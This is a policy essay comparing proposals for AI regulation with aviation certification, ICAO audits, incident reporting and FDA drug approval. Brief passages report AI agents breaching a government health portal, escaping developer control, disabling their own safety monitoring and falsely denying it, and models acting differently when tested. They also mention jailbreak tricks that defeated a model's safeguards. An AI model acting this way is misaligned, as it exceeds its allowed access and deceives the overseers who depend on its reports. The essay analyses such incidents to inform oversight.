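A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so nobody can confirm the figure with test flights. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. This holds only if the computers fail independently. A flaw in shared software could disable both at once.

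Flying has become far safer under this system. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1 in 25,000 flights leaving American and Canadian airports in 1959 ended in a fatal crash, compared with about 1 in 29 million in the United States and the EU in recent years. The paper credits increasingly strict regulation. Better engines, navigation and flight simulators also contributed, and the two figures don't show how much each factor mattered. Still, few people doubt that certification helped, so advocates of AI rules can cite aviation as a precedent their audience respects.

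### How ICAO checks governments

Aircraft cross borders, so governments need a reason to trust one another's certificates. Under Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention (FCDO 1953), a government must recognise another member's certificates and licences if the requirements behind them meet or exceed common minimum standards. The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that adopts those standards but does not certify aircraft or license pilots itself.

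ICAO members may depart from a standard, but they must disclose the departure, and other countries may refuse entry to aircraft that fall short. Under Article 38, a government that finds a standard impracticable, or prefers its own rule, must notify ICAO immediately, and ICAO then informs all the other members. If an aircraft fell short of an international airworthiness standard when its government certified it, the certificate must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft needs the permission of each foreign country it enters.

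For half a century, ICAO had no regular way to check what governments told it. It began compulsory audits in January 1999 after "widespread concerns" about the quality of safety oversight, according to ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution*. Auditors examine a country's aviation law, its regulator, and how it handles matters such as licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. They work through a standard list of questions and calculate a score:

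score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

ICAO stresses that these audits cover only the laws, resources and abilities of governments, not airlines or airports. By January 2025 it had audited or otherwise assessed 187 of its 193 members. The worst finding is a "significant safety concern", which ICAO defines as a government letting somebody operate without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk. ICAO sends the details to all its members. If the government does not fix the problem quickly, ICAO also puts a red flag beside the country's name on its website. Members accepted this publicity gradually, and did not all agree to let ICAO post audit results online until mid-2008 (AeroSafety World, 2008).

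ICAO cannot stop anyone from flying, but its audits matter because governments with large aviation markets act on the same standards. The FAA assesses any country whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or sell seats jointly with American airlines. It checks whether the country's regulator meets ICAO standards, not FAA regulations. A country that passes is rated Category 1. If it falls to Category 2, its airlines may keep their existing American routes but cannot open new ones. China and the EU have related rules, so the main markets all rely on the same minimum standards.

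### Thailand's ten years in Category 2

In March 2015 ICAO privately warned governments about Thailand. Japan blocked new flights by Thai airlines but not existing ones, and several airlines had to cancel services just before the Thai new year, according to the South China Morning Post's *Thai airlines could face ban on new flights*. ICAO issued a public red flag in June. Auditors had made 572 findings, including 33 significant safety concerns, according to CAAT's *ICAO Effective Implementation Score of Thailand increased to 65.07% after ICVM* (2019). The United States lowered Thailand's safety rating to Category 2 later that year.

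The Thai government broke up its civil aviation department, which had both regulated aviation and run airports, and gave regulation to a new authority, CAAT. British specialists helped train it. ICAO removed the red flag in October 2017, when five other countries still had one (Flight Safety Foundation, *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'*, 2017). The American restrictions lasted until April 2025, when the FAA restored Category 1 (Shepardson, *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*, 2025).

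The threat to market access evidently made the Thai government act, but the American rating may have mattered less than it seems. Thai Airways had ended its loss-making flights to the United States shortly before the downgrade, ch-aviation reports, and ten years later it had no immediate plans to resume them. Japan's restrictions immediately hurt Thai airlines because the airlines were about to add flights there.

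The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) states that 90% of the countries it rates meet ICAO standards. This figure somewhat overstates compliance worldwide, since the agency rates only countries with some interest in the American market. The threat of losing market access also has little effect on a country that has already lost it. When the FAA downgraded Russia in April 2022, the United States had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft over the invasion of Ukraine (FAA, 2022).

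### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar system for AI outside military and intelligence use. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforced them. It would not certify companies or models. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

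Leaving the inspection of companies to national regulators protects commercial and military secrets. International officials who examined the most advanced models might learn how to build them, and their home governments might want that knowledge. Under this plan, an American agency would examine American companies, and the IAIO would examine the agency. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but the country would still have to impose any penalties.

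The standards might require countries to license three things:

- models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing power for training
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers

The first figure would now cover very many developers. At the chip speed assumed earlier for a nuclear-style treaty, about 320 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. A data centre of that size would not need a licence, so the regulator would have to rely on the developer to come forward. Trager and colleagues expected governments to adjust the model threshold as training methods improved.

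A hypothetical case shows how a country could lose access to trade. Suppose Country A requires licences on paper, but its regulator has almost no technical staff and let a company release a powerful model without the required safety tests.

1. The IAIO audits Country A, reports the failure and sets a deadline for correcting it. Country A misses the deadline and loses its certificate.
2. Certified countries stop buying the company's model.
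3. A carmaker in certified Country B uses the model in its vehicles. It must replace the model or lose its sales in other certified countries.
4. Certified countries stop selling advanced chips to Country A. Its existing data centres keep running, but the company cannot expand them.
5. Country B would like to go on selling chips to Country A. If the standards make these trade limits a condition of certification, Country B would lose its own certificate by doing so.
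6. Country A hires inspectors or pays the IAIO to monitor its companies, passes a new audit and regains access.

The most original part of the design is making enforcement a condition of certification. Governments often leave it to one another to punish a violator, so nobody acts. Under this design, each government would have to keep up the restrictions to protect its own trade, and members would have to agree before they could drop them. A milder version could follow the American aviation rules and block only new models and new chip orders.

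International trade law would probably allow such restrictions, according to an appendix to the proposal, because trade agreements contain exceptions for public safety and national security. A government that relied on the safety exception might have to show the World Trade Organization that its restriction helped reduce the danger and that no reasonable alternative would restrict trade less. A shared international standard would make this easier to argue, because the restriction would be harder to dismiss as disguised protection for local companies.

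Trager and colleagues concede weaknesses in their proposal. Software is harder to control at a border than a physical product. The major powers had common interests in aviation that they lack in AI, so they might fight over who runs the organisation. Other markets could follow if an important one left, and the stricter version, with compulsory enforcement, might collapse.

Thai airlines needed foreign airports more than other countries needed Thai airlines, but the United States is in a stronger position with AI. A country that excluded American AI would give up many of the best models, and American companies also design most of the advanced chips it would need to build its own. Certification could therefore put real pressure on a small country that hosts careless developers, but much less on the United States or China, where the most capable models come from.

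### What became of the proposal

The proposal has so far had more influence on researchers than on governments. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could begin without waiting for the rest. No group of governments has yet done so, and none of the summit texts names aviation as a model.

Later work tends to borrow parts of the design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common rules against money laundering and whose members review one another's compliance without a formal treaty. Governments could use similar reviews to align national rules on, for example, how cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Trager and colleagues, who also drew on the task force, cite its finding that the share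 of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They add that nobody can easily measure whether money laundering fell as a result. Countries could likewise pass an AI organisation's audits while the danger stayed the same.

Two publications from November 2026 also use the aviation model. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises ICAO and its shipping counterpart for combining common standards, audits and incident investigations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries on, among other things, international recognition of AI certificates, joint investigations and market-access rules. These are the components of a certification system, but a country can have some of them without any international body to judge its regulator.

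Another objection is that controls run by a "club" of advanced countries could deepen global inequality, a concern Hatz reports in the research on nuclear precedents. It would apply to the IAIO if its founders wrote the standards and then cut off countries that had no part in writing them. Trager and colleagues propose board seats for countries without frontier AI and help for countries that struggle to comply. ICAO gives similar help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four other countries went there to train officials.

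### Learning from accidents and near misses

Certification and audits are meant to prevent failures, but aviation also has a system for learning from those that still happen. In many countries, accident investigators work separately from the regulator, whose own mistakes may have contributed to the accident. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can recommend changes to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, but cannot order it to make them.

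Under ICAO's standards, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. It must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built and where the airline is based, and all of them may take part. Investigators also have data from flight recorders, which does not depend on the crew's memory or honesty.

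Accidents are now too rare to reveal every danger, so aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses. The American reporting system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

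In response, the FAA funded the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports of errors and dangerous situations. NASA removes the names and alerts the industry to new hazards. The FAA generally imposes no fine or suspension for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. This gives people an incentive to report their own mistakes, and NASA has no power to punish them. It has received more than two million reports. These show what can go wrong, but because reporting is voluntary, they can't be used to measure how often it does.

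### Incident reporting in AI law

Legislators already require some AI incidents to be reported. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The European rules come from the AI Act and a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act.

| Law | Deadline | What a developer must report | Who receives the report |
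|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | The state's emergency services office |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents, in terms close to California's | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
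| The EU's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

A short deadline helps officials warn others while a danger continues, but after three days a company may know little about what went wrong. Under the European code, a company therefore starts with a brief report, then sends updates, and files a final report once it has resolved the incident.

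All three laws are closer to the duty to report an air accident than to NASA's system, because most of their duties begin only after someone has suffered serious harm. California's rule on deception comes closest to covering a near miss. It applies when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer has to judge whether the risk is materially higher.

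California also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. A whistleblower law like this shields someone who exposes an employer's conduct, whereas the protection for pilots who report to NASA also encourages them to admit their own errors, including ones nobody else noticed. An engineer who accidentally gave an AI agent too much access would have little reason to report it under a law that protected only whistleblowers.

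### What a reporting system would have to catch

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

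At least two months passed between the breach and the notification, far longer than any deadline in the table. But a tighter deadline might have made no difference. The breach caused no reported deaths or injuries, so it probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident in California, and New York's terms are similar. A comparable breach of a European health portal would be more likely to qualify, because it could violate data protection law. Deadlines also usually start when a company discovers an incident, so they do not help if nobody is looking for incidents.

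Another gap in the American state laws is that they require developers to report to officials in California or New York, but impose no general duty to tell a foreign government whose systems an agent has entered. If an American-built airliner crashed in Australia, the Australian authorities would lead the investigation and American experts would join them. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to promptly notify the affected country and the systems' owner, and to preserve the agent's records for that country's investigators.

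OpenAI has published other cases voluntarily. By 16 October it had described 19 in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The list is useful because other developers may be using agents with the same weaknesses. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and when, and its rivals don't have to contribute. A neutral body that received reports from every developer could notice a pattern where each company saw only an isolated fault, as the two airlines did on the approach to Washington in 1974.

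Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An investigator therefore cannot rely on an agent's account of its actions. The equivalent of a flight recorder would be a log that the agent cannot alter or switch off, and preferably that the developer cannot edit either.

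These cases suggest that a near-miss rule should depend on what the agent did, such as entering a system without permission or disabling a monitor, rather than on how much harm followed. The definition would need limits, because agents make many trivial errors and a regulator could receive more reports than it could review. Leniency for those who report would also need limits. If legislators copied the American aviation rule, an engineer could avoid a penalty by reporting a mistake, but a company whose agent had broken into a government database would still be responsible after reporting it.

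### Can anyone measure how often a model fails?

Critics of the aviation precedent point out that an airliner has a defined function, so engineers can list most of the ways it might fail and estimate how often each failure will occur. A general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and runs other programs. Its users keep finding new tasks for it, so nobody can state a single acceptable failure rate for all its uses.

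Testing provides only limited evidence of a model's reliability. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million tests, all of them passed. Computers can run that many, which is an advantage over test flights. But the result applies only if the tests resemble real use, and some models can detect a test and behave differently in it. Engineers also cannot calculate a model's failure rate from the known reliability of its parts, as they can for an aircraft.

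Eguiluz and colleagues reply that the kinds of harm differ but regulation has the same purpose, to prevent irreversible damage before it spreads. That supports having rules but doesn't solve the measurement problem. A regulator could reduce the problem by certifying narrower uses for which it could define failure, such as an agent that handles health records. The objection is also weak when applied to the other parts of the aviation system. ICAO can judge whether a country has trained inspectors without calculating an aircraft's failure rate, and investigators can learn from a breach without knowing how likely it was.

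### Can rules for AI wait for decades?

Aviation oversight took 54 years to get from the Chicago Convention to the first compulsory audits, and ICAO still usually needs about two years to adopt a new standard. Even at the cautious rate used earlier for the nuclear comparison, the number of chips needed to train a given model would fall ninefold in those two years, so a technical threshold could be obsolete by the time it was adopted.

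Trager and colleagues answer that governments can found an institution quickly, even if perfecting it is slow. In September 1944 President Roosevelt invited governments to Chicago, where 52 of them negotiated intensely for about a month and signed the convention on 7 December. Their proposal for AI allowed six months after a summit to agree on a new organisation's structure, with detailed standards to follow. They also suggested that a private or mixed public-private body might revise standards faster than a United Nations agency, though governments might see it as less legitimate.

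The Chicago example is encouraging but unusual. Governments expected air travel to grow after the war and needed common rules before their airlines could fly abroad. AI companies already sell across borders without any such agreement, so their governments have less reason to hurry. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that negotiations take much longer when countries' interests diverge. An AI organisation might more easily avoid the slow start to ICAO's audits, since its founders could require audits from the beginning.

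### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crews struggled to raise it. Boeing had judged that pilots would recognise such a fault and respond within seconds, so it had not treated the failure as one that could destroy the aircraft.

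The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, as American law allows. In 2020 a US House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency and that FAA oversight had been inadequate. Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development, and some officials responsible for approving the aircraft did not understand how much it had changed.

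Mutual recognition spread the mistake, because Indonesia, Ethiopia and other countries had relied on the American approval of the design. After the second crash, China and then European regulators grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and European officials carried out their own review before they let it fly again. An international audit might not have revealed the problem. The Air Current reported that a later ICAO audit found no significant safety concern at the FAA, even though the FAA was under scrutiny for its oversight of Boeing. Such audits examine whether a regulator has the right laws, staff and procedures, but a regulator with all of these can still misjudge a particular product.

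For AI regulators, the case is a warning about depending on the companies they oversee. The FAA delegated work partly because Boeing had more engineers who understood the aircraft. Trager and colleagues observe that the expertise needed to write AI standards is likewise held mostly by a few private organisations. A government that required certification but let developers' employees do most of the assessment could give the public false confidence, and other countries might accept the certificate without checking.

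Defenders of certification can fairly reply that Boeing's self-certification departed from independent oversight, and that the remaining outside checks exposed it. Investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia traced MCAS's role in the crashes, regulators grounded the aircraft for at least twenty months in most of the world, and in December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. Whether AI developers should face outside approval and audits at all is a separate dispute, in which medicines are a more common comparison than aircraft. If developers do face them, the regulator will need enough experts of its own to notice when a company has left something out.

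## Should AI models be tested like medicines?

Before a company may sell a new medicine in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine works and is safe enough for its purpose. Governments could adopt all or part of this system for AI. They could require only pre-market testing, meaning tests that a product must pass before its maker may sell or release it, or they could also give a regulator the power to refuse approval.

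In 2023, Gary Marcus asked the Senate for an FDA-style review of AI. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, described a possible executive order that would treat new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026).

### The disasters behind American drug law

In 1937 a Tennessee company called Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug used to treat infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and had tested the mixture's flavour but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required safety tests, so the FDA could seize the bottles only because Massengill had labelled the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

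Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling.

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, and each request delayed the decision. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies, according to Eguiluz and colleagues. The United States had far fewer cases, including some from samples the company had given to more than a thousand doctors in a loosely run trial.

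Eguiluz and colleagues use thalidomide to show why medicines need strict regulation. But in the United States, the 1938 law had already allowed Kelsey to keep the drug off the market. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 closed other gaps. They required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to inform the FDA before testing it on people. Companies could also no longer sell a new drug simply because the FDA had not objected to it.

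Both laws followed injuries that everybody could see, which advocates of a similar law for AI mostly cannot point to.

### How a drug gets approved

1. The company tests the substance in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. The trials may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects.
2. In phase 1, a few dozen volunteers take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose.
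3. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, which gives a first indication of whether it works.
4. In phase 3, researchers usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to a few thousand patients.
5. The company applies for approval for a particular use. FDA specialists examine the data, often for about ten months, and approve or refuse.
6. After approval, the company reports side effects. The FDA can demand new warnings or further studies, and can withdraw its approval.

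The company carries the burden of proof throughout. It pays for the trials, and if the results are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved.

Even a large trial can miss rare side effects. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to tests of AI models, a side effect that none of 3,000 patients suffers could still affect almost one patient in 1,000. That would mean almost 1,000 injuries among a million patients, which is why monitoring continues after approval.

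### The European alternative

Most products in Europe, from toys to lifts, go on sale without any official approval. Since 1985, European law has set general safety requirements for many kinds of product and left the technical details to standards bodies. A maker that follows the official standards benefits from a presumption that its product is legal. For most products the maker does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Riskier products need a check by an independent organisation called a notified body. National authorities inspect goods that are already on sale and can order a dangerous one off the market. (Medicines are an exception, and need approval in Europe as they do in America.)

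This system lets harmless products reach shops quickly, but it depends on honest makers and competent checkers. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years, although a German notified body had certified its quality system. The scandal broke in 2010 and led the EU to tighten its rules on medical devices.

Hatz observes that the EU's AI Act draws on risk management from product-safety law. The act also uses that law's notified bodies, official standards and CE mark. Software for sorting job applications, for example, is "high-risk" under the act, but the company that sells it does its own assessment. Some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features may need a notified body to assess them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late.

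The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, assumed that each AI system had an intended purpose. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Developers of the most capable models must notify the Commission, test the models and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission to release them. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group.

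| | American drug law | European product-safety law | EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the product? | The maker, after showing the FDA its plan | The maker, plus a notified body for riskier products | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Who decides on release? | The FDA | The maker, once it has completed the required checks | The developer |
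| What can officials do afterwards? | Withdraw approval | Order the product off the market | Demand that the developer restrict or withdraw the model |

### From Bletchley to the safety institutes

Before the Bletchley summit, Sunak complained that AI companies were being left to "mark their own homework". On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and leading companies, which did not include China, backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

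The plan borrowed the idea of an outside check from older regulation but gave the institutes no power over release. In August 2024 the American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to major models "prior to and following their public release", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes them. They did not require anyone to publish the test results, and they left out other leading developers.

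A joint test by the two institutes in 2024 shows how this differs from drug approval. They examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and the American institute found that publicly known tricks defeated its built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes, which noted that other models had similar weaknesses, published their report after Anthropic had released the model. The finding was useful to researchers and the company, but it could not delay the release the way a bad trial result can delay a drug.

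Both institutes have since changed their names. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at about an eighth of the British one's.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
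| Access to new models | Voluntary | Voluntary, under agreements with five companies |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Access widened in May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the American centre. Federal News Network reported that the centre had by then completed 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, with only about 30 staff.

The American centre then became less independent and less open. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned, and it stopped publishing its research. In the article that ABC News carried, former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. A White House official had already confirmed a plan to move three senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that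 politicians could alter or suppress the findings, while others hope that the move will bring the centre influence and money. Outsiders cannot tell which has happened as long as the results stay secret.

The British institute depends on American companies and therefore on American goodwill. The Trump administration once asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It reversed this request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A drug regulator doesn't have this problem, because a company that withholds its data cannot sell the drug.

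### Licensing bills in Congress

In September 2023, four months after their hearing with Altman and Marcus, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an American AI law. Under it, an independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses like facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before release and report incidents.

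Congress did not adopt the framework, which critics attacked as a gift to large companies. Two years later the senators introduced a less demanding bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test the most advanced models. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model, but the bill set no passing score. The department would also recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

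Interest revived in 2026 after AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

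Senate negotiators went further that month and discussed letting the government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). They also considered a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That would move part of the burden of proof onto developers, as drug law does. In October Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals.

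### The White House order of June 2026

Hassett made his comparison a month after Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit old flaws in widely used software. Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but postponed the ceremony that day, saying "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

President Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The postponed draft had allowed 90 days, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right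 Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or "preclearance". David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, said the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). That is slightly too strong, because the order does not create a licence but Congress or a later order still could.

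The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. It suggests that government-funded research centres, which take no money from developers, should assess the standards. The FDA also combines the two roles, but drug companies and the public can read its standards, and a company can challenge a refusal in court.

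The US administration finished designing its voluntary AI safety tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

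### Who can refuse a release?

Government testing before release has reached the third step on the scale of traction, because institutes have staff and agreements to carry it out. EU law also requires developers to test their own models. A regulator's power to refuse release has made much less progress in Europe and the United States. With some partial exceptions, no law in either place requires a developer to obtain safety approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

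On 12 June, ten days after Trump's order, the American government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching the models off for everybody. The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic promised to give federal testers early access to future models, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

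OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) concludes that the United States may have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, without due process. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval for AI. He still considers the FDA more predictable than this arrangement, because it has an established process and must decide on technical grounds.

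The episode shows that the American government can take a frontier model off the market. But the government acted after release, without a published test and under a law written for another purpose, so the action was more like an improvised product recall than drug approval. Anthropic itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent "statutory process".

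China comes closer to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials have tested models' answers themselves and can delay a launch. But their main concern is political content, and the system resembles China's older internet controls, so China did not need the example of medicines to adopt it.

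Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous general-purpose model, and to fine those that ignore the order. Like a product-safety authority, it can use this power once a product is on the market. The FDA already regulates AI in medical devices, and has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use it, such as software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke.

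### Making developers prove safety

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, examined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model for AI regulation in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It found that the FDA is valuable largely because it forces companies to produce information. Drug makers run expensive trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. The institute also stressed that drug makers must prove a benefit, whereas AI developers rarely have to show that a product works as advertised. It did not recommend copying the whole agency, and thought FDA-style rules would suit some parts of the AI industry better than others.

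*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposed a similar burden of proof without tying it to medicines. A developer of high-risk AI would have to present evidence that its activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator. The technical evidence would cover how the model behaves, what happens inside it and how the developer trained it. The developer would also submit evidence about its organisation, such as its security, safety culture and plans for emergencies. As in drug law, a lack of evidence would count against the developer.

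Engineers call such an argument a safety case. British law has required one for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An operator may not run a platform until the Health and Safety Executive has accepted its case.

OpenAI adopted the term "safety case" in November 2026. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it now uses safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. This is part of what Wasil and colleagues wanted, but no regulator sets the limits or decides whether the argument is good enough. OpenAI judges its own evidence while under pressure to release products, much as a drug company would if it could approve its own trials. The reviews may still improve its decisions, because staff have to write down why they think a model is safe, and others can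 look for mistakes.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the audits are annual rather than a condition for releasing each model, a company could release several models between two audits, and the auditor may be examining decisions about products that millions of people already use. The PIP scandal is a reason to check how auditors work as well as whether a company has one.

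### Does a general model have a use to approve?

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use after weighing its risks and benefits for the patients it would treat. A cancer drug can be approved despite side effects that nobody would accept in a headache pill. A general-purpose model has no stated use, so a regulator could not weigh its risks and benefits in the same way.

Drugs and AI models differ less in this respect than they seem to. American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, and often do. A regulator could also test a model for particular dangers instead of judging everything it does. Just Security argues that hacking is the best place to start, because there is a yes-or-no answer to whether a software flaw exists and whether a model exploits it. It describes tests for help with biological weapons as more contested.

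The Fable dispute suggests that even hacking tests need judgement. Anthropic agreed that the model had found software flaws during the government's demonstration. It disputed whether this mattered, arguing that the flaws were minor, already known and within reach of other public models. The same ability helps defenders repair software. A test can measure what a model can do, but somebody still has to decide how much capability is acceptable. The FDA makes similar judgements about side effects, guided by published rules and past decisions built up over decades.

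### A product that keeps changing

A pill has a fixed formula, but an AI model can behave differently after further training or when a user connects it to other software. Developers also update their models and safeguards after release, so a test result may not apply to the version in use.

Drug law partly addresses changes made after approval, because a company must report changes to an approved medicine and get permission for important ones. The FDA has adapted this for medical software that uses AI. A maker can describe in advance the updates it plans and how it will test them, then make those updates without a new application. A regulator of frontier models could similarly list the changes that require new tests. This would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since people can modify their own copies without telling the developer.

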